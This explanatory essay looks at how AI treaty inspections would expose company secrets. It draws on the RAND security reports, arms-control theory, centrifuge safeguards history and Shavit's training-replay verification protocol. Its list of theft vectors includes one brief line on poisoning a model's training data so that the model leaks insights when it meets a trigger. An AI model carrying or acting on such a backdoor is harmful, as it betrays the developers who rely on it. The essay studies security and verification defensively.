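# Ideas and Artifacts as AI Trade Secrets Exposed to Treaty Inspectors

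## Two kinds of AI secret and how each leaves a company

An international treaty on artificial intelligence would need a way to check that its members comply. Arms control treaties often rely on inspectors, and people who propose AI treaties have borrowed this method. An inspector acting for one party visits another party's laboratories or data centres and compares what is there with what that party has declared. The inspector may be a person or, in some proposals, a computer system. The inspected side, called the host, may be a company or a state. Verification researchers call the host the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

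Inspectors would want to visit the same places where AI companies keep their trade secrets. Some of those secrets are ideas, such as a trick that makes training cheaper, and an idea leaves the company when an outsider sees and understands it. Others are artifacts, large digital objects such as a finished model, which leave only when somebody copies the files. An inspector who sees the wrong screen may therefore learn an idea by accident, but would not take a finished model that way.

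### What an inspector would check

No AI treaty with inspectors exists yet, so how inspections would work is a matter of proposals and guesswork. The limits usually proposed are on the computing power used to train one model and on the number of advanced chips a party runs. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. This takes a great deal of chip time for the largest models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting models from theft, cites an estimate of thousands of chip-years for OpenAI's GPT-4. The host would declare its training runs, with dates, chips and amounts of computing, and the inspector would have to establish that the declaration is true and complete.

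Some evidence, such as a chip count or an electricity reading, is harmless to share because it reveals little about how the host trains its models. But it doesn't show much about what the chips were doing either, and a host that wanted to cheat could run a forbidden job on declared machines. To rule that out, the inspector needs logs, training code, samples of data, or perhaps a training replay, in which somebody re-runs part of a declared run to see whether the result matches. All of these also reveal information about the host's methods.

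### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) state this difficulty precisely in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that a deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be detected that the host prefers to comply, and whatever else the monitoring side learns must not give it too large a military advantage. In their example, inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it more effectively, or how strong the host is in other respects.

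Their formal model has two states, A and B. In each round A offers B a settlement of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on arming in secret. Arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A notices a secret attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. With slightly simplified symbols, a deal without inspections can hold only if

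δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value the deal saves for both sides by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ is a discount factor just below one. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can withhold as punishment, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because A detects it or because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, W − V = 30, k = 0.5, and δ close enough to one to ignore, the deal holds only if A catches at least one secret attempt in six.

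Inspections raise τ, but they can also worsen B's expected outcome in a conflict and improve A's. If that shift is large enough, A does better by taking the information and breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that under some conditions no level of openness works, because any level that would reassure A would reveal too much for B to be safe.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it had nothing to hide but feared the United States would use the transparency to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, and the most successful limit of the period covered only the building of capital ships, the largest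 warships, which other powers could track through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that each side's hawks are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would satisfy them reveal too much.

AI training is harder to monitor from a distance than a battleship. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph does not show which program is running inside, so a treaty about training relies more on inspections than a treaty about ships did.

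The model's assumption that B's disadvantage lasts only while B is open also fits AI badly. In the model, if B shuts the inspectors out in the next round, both sides' prospects in a conflict go back to what they were. That is a fair simplification for the position of a missile battery, which an army can move. But an inspector who has understood a training method still knows it after the visit, whatever the host does next.

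### Sorting the secrets

How much an AI company loses by admitting inspectors therefore depends on what kinds of secrets it holds. The table sorts the main ones by kind. A mixed object is a file that somebody can copy, like an artifact, or read for the ideas in it.

| Secret | What it is | Kind | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training; with its code, they let anyone run it | Artifact | Someone copies very large files |
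| Dataset | The text, images, code or other material that a model learns from | Artifact | Someone copies very large files |
| Architecture | The layout of the model: what parts it has and how they connect | Idea | Someone sees or hears a description |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that engineers choose before training, such as how many examples the model processes at once | Idea | Someone remembers or notes down the values |
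| Schedule | A plan for changing a setting during training, most often the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the weights | Idea | Someone remembers a sentence or a curve |
| Source code, configuration files, design documents | Written instructions and explanations | Mixed object | Someone copies the file, or reads it |

Some secrets don't fit neatly into either category. Weights are the clearest example of an artifact, yet RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture, which is an idea, from their structure. A dataset is an artifact, but the rule engineers used to filter it is an idea that can be stated briefly. Source code can be either. An attentive reader can take away a ten-line function as easily as an idea, while a training system of tens of thousands of lines is more like an artifact because no visitor will remember it. The important question for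 an inspection is how much information must leave the company before someone else can use the secret.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The fullest account of ideas as AI trade secrets is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which RAND, an American research organisation, published in July 2026 as a companion to its report on weights. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition excludes model weights and raw datasets. It also excludes what everyone in the field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust the weights), unless a company has packaged it into its own implementation.

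The definition covers three stages of a model's life. Insights from before and during the main training include new architectures, such as the transformer behind today's language models, as well as training algorithms, ways of cleaning data, and findings about how performance grows with scale. Post-training insights improve a model after the main training, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision or by having it write out its reasoning before it answers.

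The definition of insights includes practical implementations, so it is wider than "idea" in the strict sense and covers much of what the table calls a mixed object. It groups ideas with implementations because a training recipe often exists at once as code, as an internal document and as something its inventors know. A company that secures only one of these can still lose the recipe through the other two.

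Four properties determine how exposed an insight is, and two more determine how much it is worth. Size is how much information the insight contains, and a few lines of pseudocode are short enough to memorize. Access is the number of people inside the company who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where it is kept, whether in a repository, on a slide, in a configuration file or only in someone's memory. Memory includes tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by practice or personal contact and never fully write down. Observability is how far outsiders can work the insight out from a model's published scores, outputs or speed. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before rivals find it or something better replaces it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at weeks to years.

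Observability deserves more attention than it usually gets from hosts that expect inspectors. If rivals can already infer a technique from the product, the host loses very little when an inspector sees it in the code. The paper gives the concept of reasoning models as an example that outsiders notice easily, and a subtle training trick that leaves no signature as one they almost never notice. An inspection mainly puts the second kind of secret at risk.

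An insight can apparently be very valuable and still small enough to leak easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that something like the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Two terabytes and one sentence

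A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. This is consistent with RAND's remark that frontier models (the most capable of their time) take up terabytes of storage. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer the file in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, and a portable drive can hold all of it. Copying a model is therefore easy for anyone who can plug in a device or open a network connection. If the thief carries the copy out on a device, a guard at the door can detect the theft by finding it.

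Without a device, the visitor has only speech and memory. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how fast speakers of 17 languages convey information. Languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so the rates are nearly equal, at about 39 bits per second according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French national research centre (CNRS). At that rate, a person would need roughly 13,000 years to recite the model nonstop. Storing each weight in four bits, as engineers sometimes do to save memory, would reduce that to about 3,250 years.

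A learning-rate schedule might be "warm up for two thousand steps, hold the rate steady, then lower it in a straight line to zero over the last fifth of training." That is about thirty syllables. The languages in the study carry between five and eight bits per syllable, so the description contains perhaps 150 to 250 bits and takes four to six seconds to say.

The comparison is crude. The figure of 39 bits measures how hard it is to guess the next syllable rather than technical content, and a listener must already know how training works to understand the sentence about the schedule. But the gap is more than ten orders of magnitude, so a different estimate of the rate of speech wouldn't close it.

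The difference in size also determines which defences work. RAND's recommended measures against more capable state-sponsored thieves include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At 1 megabit per second, for example, the trillion-weight model would take 185 days to get out, which gives the company time to notice. The schedule would take a quarter of a millisecond, and a limit tight enough to stop it would also stop all work.

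In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was talking about industrial espionage, chiefly by China, and added that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding. He gave no example, and he was asking the American government for help at the time, but the sum is plausible. In the same interview he spoke of training runs that cost a billion dollars, and a trick that cut the computing for one such run by a tenth would save about $100 million.

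### How ideas get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their catalogue of leaks mostly from expert judgment. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco, with ten experts attending in person and ten contributing in writing. Participants rated how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers of different strength, and how well particular defences would hold. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or needlessly strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length, searched the literature for real cases, and took comments on a draft.

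They ended with 44 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods by which an adversary could get at an insight. Thirty-eight come over from the 2024 report, since most ways of stealing a model's weights will also serve for stealing the code next to them. Six are new, and the authors explain that these apply to insights mainly because people can communicate insights:

- former employees, who carry what they know to the next job and may not realise that it is secret
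- elicitation, in which an adversary steers an innocent-seeming conversation until the other person gives something away
- surveillance from outside a building, by telescope, directional microphone or drone
- surveillance from inside, by a hidden microphone or camera
- shoulder surfing, which is simply looking at someone's screen or workspace
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights when it meets a trigger

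The catalogue doesn't mention treaty inspectors, but their work consists largely of looking at screens and asking engineers questions, which the catalogue lists as shoulder surfing and elicitation. It also defines theft by what happens to the insight, so an insider who is allowed to see an insight still acts without authorization by passing it to someone who isn't. An inspector who reports a training trick to a ministry at home would fit that definition.

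The paper's real cases are also relevant to visits. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American officials did not discover until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted microphones in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. In both cases the victims let the devices in themselves. The paper also cites a 2016 experiment in which hired hackers tried to pick up sensitive information by eye in 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent took less than fifteen minutes. The experiment covered offices of all sorts and counted far more than trade secrets as "sensitive", so the figure is weak evidence of how much a visitor would grasp of an AI laboratory's methods, though it does suggest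 that people leave sensitive information visible on their screens.

Workshop participants were consistently most worried about human intelligence (bribery, seduction, planted staff, careless talk). They also rated several vectors, including former employees, as open to even the weakest class of attacker. The panel included many security engineers, security managers and espionage specialists, and the participant list has only one person under AI research. Such a panel knows how secrets leave organisations, but is less able to judge how much of a training method a competent stranger could pick up in an afternoon, which is what a host would most like to know. The paper doesn't estimate the damage from any particular theft.

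### Servers for weights, compartments for ideas

Both RAND reports define five security levels, each matched to a level of attacker. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state that assigns about a thousand specialists to one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The security levels for insights supplement those for weights.

The central rule for weights is that, from the second level on, they are kept on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. At the third level, the people who work with them do so through software that makes copying harder. The fourth level isolates the storage and limits its output. These measures are feasible because, as RAND observed, people run weights constantly but rarely need to read them. The model's architecture, by contrast, is a much smaller piece of information, many more engineers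 need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", which is part of why RAND concentrated on weights in 2024.

This helps a host that has weights to protect. An inspector, much like the company's own staff, can watch a model run or ask it questions without having a copy of the weights.

No such rule works for ideas, because people have to understand an idea to work with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets so that no one person holds them all. At the second level, this is only a habit of sharing sensitive work with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments with codewords, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of what passes between them. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, researchers work in physically separate, shielded buildings, nobody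 belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and staff may have to live on site. The experts agreed that ideas need compartments but disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the disruption to a research laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each organisation.

The paper illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, whose team prepares training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the other team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. At the third, a cleared researcher writes the summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those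 two compartments. By the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who have no clearance for technical content.

Like Dr. Chen, an inspector has a question about a training run and doesn't need the recipe. But Dr. Chen can trust the summary she is given, while an inspector is there to check the host's account of the run. The inspector also tends to need to see the code, data and hardware together, because a declaration about a training run covers all three, and compartments exist to stop any one person from putting them together. A company at the fifth level would therefore have to give a visitor from a rival power broader access than its own senior researchers have.

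### What a thief gains

A thief who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, adapt it with further training and sell its services, without doing any of the original research. According to RAND, the thief also needs only the architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These prices are from 2024 and out of date, but running a model is still far cheaper than making one.

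Someone who steals an idea, such as a better training method, gets no model to run but can use the idea to improve each model they later train on their own hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a generative advantage. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If an adversary had obtained the technique before its inventors published it, every language model the adversary later trained would have been better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are, in certain respects, worth more than any single model.

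Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain per year. In the CFR interview, Amodei put the gain at about fourfold a year. Both figures combine everyone's improvements, published and secret, small and large, so they can't be used to value any one of them. They do show how quickly a laboratory would fall behind if it missed them all.

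Once someone has copied a model's weights or learned an idea, the company can't take either back. It has a better chance of stopping the weights from leaving, because the copy is on a physical drive until it gets out and guards can look for it, whereas they can't confiscate an inspector's memory. A stolen model can also resemble the original when someone tests it, but a borrowed training technique is hard to detect in a new model that the borrower built.

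Using an idea takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so its value depends on who receives it. A small group without a data centre would much rather have the weights. A state or company that already trains large models would gain much more from a method that makes all its training cheaper than from one more model, and most parties to a serious AI treaty would already train such models. Inspectors from a country with few chips still pose some risk to a host because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a recipient who cannot use an insight can sell it to one who can.

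## Gas centrifuge plants, where looking was the risk

Nuclear inspectors met this problem decades ago in plants that enrich uranium. From November 1980 to March 1983, the states that held centrifuge technology negotiated with two inspectorates over how far inspectors could go into the centrifuge halls. The talks were called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, after the six states: the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three were partners in the enrichment company Urenco. The inspectorates were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom, which does similar work in the European Community.

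According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on released government documents, agreement had been out of reach for over a decade, mainly because of disputes about access to sensitive areas. Even the Urenco partners disagreed. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, without them.

### What a centrifuge hall shows

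A gas centrifuge spins a tube, called the rotor, very fast inside a sealed casing. Operators fill the rotor with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Spinning drives the heavier gas towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas to the next stage and its poorer gas back to an earlier one.

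Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. Safeguards rules set the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both kinds of uranium if the operator rearranges the pipes or feeds the product through again. Inspectors therefore had to establish that nobody was making highly enriched uranium in the centrifuge halls and that no declared uranium was going missing. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) lists the IAEA's goals as detecting 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month, with "high confidence", and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium within a year, with a probability of 50 percent.

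A visitor who knew centrifuges could learn other things in the same hall. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) describes how the company improved its machines by making the rotors longer and faster. Its fourth generation did about ten times the separating work of the first. Urenco also changed how it mounted the machines, singly or in blocks, and how it managed their heat. Rotor length and speed are both worth knowing because, in theory, the most separating work a rotor can do grows in proportion to its length and to the fourth power of its wall speed.

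The casing hides the rotor, but the casing's height sets an upper limit on the rotor's length. Someone who knows the plant's capacity and counts the centrifuges can also estimate the average capacity per machine. Analysts learn from pictures of centrifuges too. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, a report on Iran's advanced centrifuges, relies partly on publicly available images. But seeing the casing doesn't reveal the rotor's alloy, the design of its bearings or how precisely its parts must fit.

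### From the hall floor to the roof

In April 1981 the American side gave the other participants *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a paper on a large plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of what type of radiation detector to use, where to put it and who would handle it, and reduced them to ten strategies.

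Under the most open strategy, inspectors would walk the floor with portable detectors between once a week and once a month, at short notice. Gordon and colleagues judged that this offered the best chance of catching misuse and carried the greatest risk of exposing important technology. The most closed strategies put detectors on the roof or behind ports in the walls, so inspectors would rarely need to enter. Under intermediate strategies, an inspector might ride an overhead crane, perhaps reached by a covered stairway, or wait outside while plant staff carried sealed instruments through the hall. Gordon and colleagues rejected having staff carry a camera around for the inspector, because the staff could misrepresent where they were.

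These judgments were preliminary, and Gordon and colleagues stress that they had not established how well any of the ten would work. Still, the list shows the trade-off between transparency and security in unusual detail, because almost every step that moved the inspector away from the machines also removed some means of checking them.

### Limited-frequency unannounced access

The project chose limited-frequency unannounced access, which let inspectors into the halls, but only infrequently and at times the operator could not predict. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, a summary based on the project's own text, reports that the participants thought this the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

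Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspectors give between 24 hours and a week of notice for routine inspections, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides that quotes the text. For the cascade halls, operators agreed to let inspectors in within two hours of a request, which could come during an announced inspection or without warning. Two hours is enough to find escorts and put sensitive items out of sight, but presumably too short to restore a rearranged cascade. The standard agreement also lets the state send its own people with the inspectors, provided they don't delay or impede the inspectors' work.

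For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the usual measure of enrichment capacity), the negotiators expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. In 2006 Boyer and colleagues put the actual number of unannounced hall visits, outside scheduled inspections, at 6 to 10 a year.

Inspectors look for pipes missing from the drawings, places where someone could feed in or draw off uranium, and changes in how the machines are connected. At Urenco's plants they compared the equipment with drawings and photographs, which the repetitive layout made easier. A later IAEA design guide sorts activities in a hall into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may watch and those the host should conceal. It suggests fixed routes that keep proprietary technology out of view but leave the necessary pipes visible.

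The same guide allows curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a particular spot would not protect the secret well enough. The guide was written decades after the 1983 agreement and isn't binding, but it shows how the IAEA came to interpret the arrangement.

Inspectors can take radiation readings and, in some cases, samples. At Capenhurst, Urenco's British plant, they used a detector on the cascade pipes to confirm that the gas inside was low-enriched. Since 1996, inspectors have also wiped surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

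Operators or national authorities typically don't allow video surveillance in the centrifuge halls, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). Sensitive drawings and photographs typically stay at the plant in an enclosure that the state and the IAEA seal jointly, so inspectors can consult them on the next visit and be sure that nobody has altered them.

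Urenco also tested an instrument that could do some of the checking without anyone entering the hall. It sat on a product pipe outside the area of the unannounced visits and measured two things, the gamma rays from uranium-235 (γ) and the gas pressure (p). The enrichment followed from

E = Kγ / p

where K is a constant. For safeguards purposes the result could be as short as "low enrichment confirmed" or "not confirmed". Baker and colleagues report that the trials at Capenhurst worked well. By the time Urenco held a conference on safeguards in 2009, however, many of the delegates thought the instrument too expensive and its software awkward. They also agreed that machines could not replace inspectors on site, who can notice things that nobody thought to measure.

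The 1983 rules left one form of cheating almost untouched. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the normal level and take it away again, without making anything highly enriched or disturbing the declared stock. Boyer and colleagues complained that the IAEA was going to these plants up to 17 to 21 times a year with no ability to detect this. In their example, an operator uses a hidden fifth of a 1,000-tonne plant and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity. With 351 days available for cheating and r random inspections, the chance of detection is

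1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

which first passes 50 percent at r = 13. The negotiators had not addressed undeclared feed at all, so stricter secrecy in the halls doesn't explain this gap.

### Missing uranium and learned designs

The agreement had to deal with both the risk that the host would divert uranium and the risk that an inspector would steal the centrifuge design.

Inspectors can check the amount of uranium in a plant against the operator's books. They pick cylinders at random, weigh them, measure their radiation, send samples to a laboratory and seal the cylinders they have checked. Durst and colleagues explain that the IAEA may ask for more checks when unexplained differences approach 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and may report the matter to its Board of Governors if the differences persist. At 5 percent enrichment, that amount is contained in 1.5 tonnes of uranium, or about 2.2 tonnes of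 hexafluoride, which is roughly one full product cylinder. The method has measurement errors, but it works because removing uranium leaves less in the plant to measure.

When an inspector learns a centrifuge design, the host still has all its machines and drawings, so no inventory will show a loss. The host might find out years later, when a similar machine turns up abroad and it is too late to undo the damage. The rules therefore had to keep inspectors from learning the design in the first place, by limiting the number of visits, the routes and the views. Drawings were a partial exception because they are physical objects as well as records of ideas, so the parties could at least lock up the paper.

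Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* records general agreement that centrifuge technology must remain a state secret, and notes a "dichotomy" between that secrecy and the curiosity a good inspector needs. Staff of Euratom and the enrichment companies had security clearance from their own countries, but IAEA staff did not, and some delegates asked how anyone could trust uncleared people with sensitive information. There were similar worries about sending monitoring data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where people unknown to the host state might see it.

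It's hard to tell how well the limits protected the technology. About nine years after these visits began, Baker and colleagues wrote that inspectors had been able to confirm that Urenco's plants made only low-enriched uranium. They mention no loss of designs, but an operator might not notice one.

### What A. Q. Khan took

Urenco had already lost centrifuge designs by the time the talks began, though not to an inspector. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the plant at Almelo, and in 1974 spent about two weeks there helping to translate German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and information about the parts suppliers. Pakistan built centrifuges from this material, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and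 North Korea. The affair became public in 1979, a year before the Hexapartite project started.

A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, though a conviction could not have recovered the designs. An appeal court then threw it out because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

Khan's access was nothing like an inspector's, although people cite his case as proof of the harm that access to a centrifuge plant can do. He had more than three years, a job that required him to read the plans, and colleagues he could question. Even then he lacked some of what he needed, and in 1976 he wrote to a former colleague, Frits Veerman, asking for more technical details. An inspector who walks past the casings for an hour or two with an escort would learn far less. If anything, the case suggests that drawings and supplier lists need more protection than what an inspector can see from the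 aisle.

That holds mainly for a state starting from nothing, which must also acquire much practical skill. A state that already builds centrifuges might need only one detail, such as how a competitor mounts its machines, and its inspector could learn that by looking.

### Pipes are visible and programs are not

AI treaties could use some of these methods. An inspector could compare code with a reference copy that stays with the host under joint seal, or use an instrument that reports only whether a run is within the limit. The reason for limiting in advance what inspectors can see also applies to AI.

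The physical arrangements used in centrifuge plants would not work in a data centre. In a centrifuge hall, the inspector needed to see the pipes and the host mostly needed to hide the machines, so a well-chosen route or a curtain could often keep the machines out of view. A chip looks the same whatever algorithm it is running, so an inspector walking through a data centre would learn little about either the host's training methods or its compliance with the treaty. To check compliance, the inspector has to look at code and logs, and the same line may contain both the evidence and the secret.

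Uranium accounting has no good counterpart for model weights either. An inventory can show that a cylinder of uranium was stolen, but it would not show that weights were copied, because the original stays in place.

An AI host may be better off than a centrifuge operator in one respect, because many AI insights lose their advantage within months. A centrifuge design could stay useful for a long time. Urenco designed its machines to run for more than ten years without maintenance, and some first-generation ones were still working in 1994. Delaying an inspector's access would have done little to protect such a design, but an AI developer might protect some insights by delaying access to its code. The delay would also give a cheating host time to finish a forbidden training run.

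## Data-centre visits, training replays and code reviews

Proposed inspections of AI developers range from counting chips in a data centre to reading the developer's code and research notes. A training replay falls between these, with a machine repeating part of a training run, ideally without any outsider seeing what goes into it. How much a host exposes depends on which of these inspections a treaty requires, which depends mostly on what the treaty forbids.

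### What an inspector can see in a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors might check at a data centre. Inspectors could match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, confirm that the chips are of approved types, calculate the site's total computing power and look for signs of tampering. They could also analyse logs of chip activity and examine records of large training runs.

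Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that physical visits to data centres should be nearly harmless. An inspector relying on human senses alone, they say, would perceive only such things as the building's layout, the hardware inventory and the connections between machines, which the inspector is there to examine. They take encouragement from the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Its inspectors worked in much more sensitive places, and the two sides negotiated at length over what the inspectors could see.

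The claim is convincing for weights and training methods, because a chip looks the same whatever it is running. A technician's screen might show more, but the host can switch it off before the visit. The claim doesn't extend to the logs and training records on Wasil and colleagues' list, because a person or a machine has to read them and they may contain details of the training.

The connections between chips also reveal more than they seem to. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide its weights into pieces called shards, one per chip, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Engineers may also run several copies of the model on different data and combine the copies' adjustments after every step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the paper that proposed the training replay, explains that both arrangements move large blocks of numbers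 between chips, so developers prefer data-centre chips with fast links. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for a high-end consumer graphics card.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggest basing a treaty limit on this dependence. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry a finished model's text output, but not the adjustments that the group would have to exchange with other groups to train a model together.

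Suppose each group holds a copy of the trillion-weight model described earlier. After every training step, each group would have to send out about 2 terabytes of adjustments, which takes 4.4 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. A run of 100,000 steps would therefore take about fifty years. An inspector could check the bandwidth limit by examining the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code.

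A visitor who traced the cables could learn how many chips share fast links, which suggests how many chips the host can spread one copy of a model across during training. The speed of the slower links suggests how often the copies can combine their results. The wiring sets upper limits, as the height of the centrifuge casing did for the rotor inside. But the same wiring supports many programs, and the host may not use all of its capacity.

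If the host bought a standard system, a rival would probably learn little from its wiring that isn't in the supplier's brochure. A host that designed its own network has more to lose, because the design is an idea and an inspector can see part of it. The Oxford claim fits that host less well. Researchers are also finding ways to train across slow links, and as these methods improve, both rivals and treaty inspectors will learn less from the wiring.

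Some hosts may care more about keeping the location of their chips secret than about protecting anything inside the data centre. Harack and colleagues point out that an army that depends on AI chips won't want an adversary to know where they all are. They advise states to keep AI hardware away from military sites where possible.

Inspectors could also learn about the hardware without entering the data centre. Shavit notes that the host could remove the servers holding the selected chips, take out their storage and send the servers to a neutral site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on enforcing American export controls, rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as somewhat less established, and as invasive mainly during equipment setup.

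None of these methods shows what the chips computed last month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as something states could use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. That may be enough for a treaty that limits how many chips a party owns, but under a treaty about training, inspectors need evidence that lasts until their next visit.

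### How the training replay works

Shavit's protocol would have the chips produce that evidence. At random moments during training, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the chip and copy the shard of weights in its memory to the host's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the shard, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Anyone who has the shard can compute the same string, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the shard from it. The chip would keep the hash for the inspector. The moments have to be random, or the host could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

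Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check each one's serial number, collect the hashes and look for tampering. The sample need not be large. Suppose a host owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 990 of them for thirty days, which on H100s would be roughly the computing that went into Google's 2022 model PaLM. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the secret run has a 95 percent chance of holding one. A randomly chosen chip is then incriminating with a probability q of about 0.0094. The chance that s inspections catch the run is

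1 − (1 − q)^s

which reaches 90 percent at about 245 chips a month. A run fifty times as large would need so many chips that about five inspections a month would do. Larger violations therefore require fewer visits, which also helps a host that dislikes visitors.

The host must supply a training transcript to account for each hash the inspectors collect. The transcript has three parts: the settings and code, the data in the order used for training, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, saved at intervals. At first the host hands over only hashes of these parts, which commits it to one transcript without revealing the contents.

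Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector chooses a few segments. For a segment of k steps, a computer starts from one checkpoint, W_i, and trains on the declared data with the declared code and settings. It arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, W′_(i+k), and accepts the segment if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The left-hand side measures the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is needed because tiny hardware differences make two honest repetitions diverge. To account for a chip's snapshot, the computer compares the matching slice of the weights with the logged shard.

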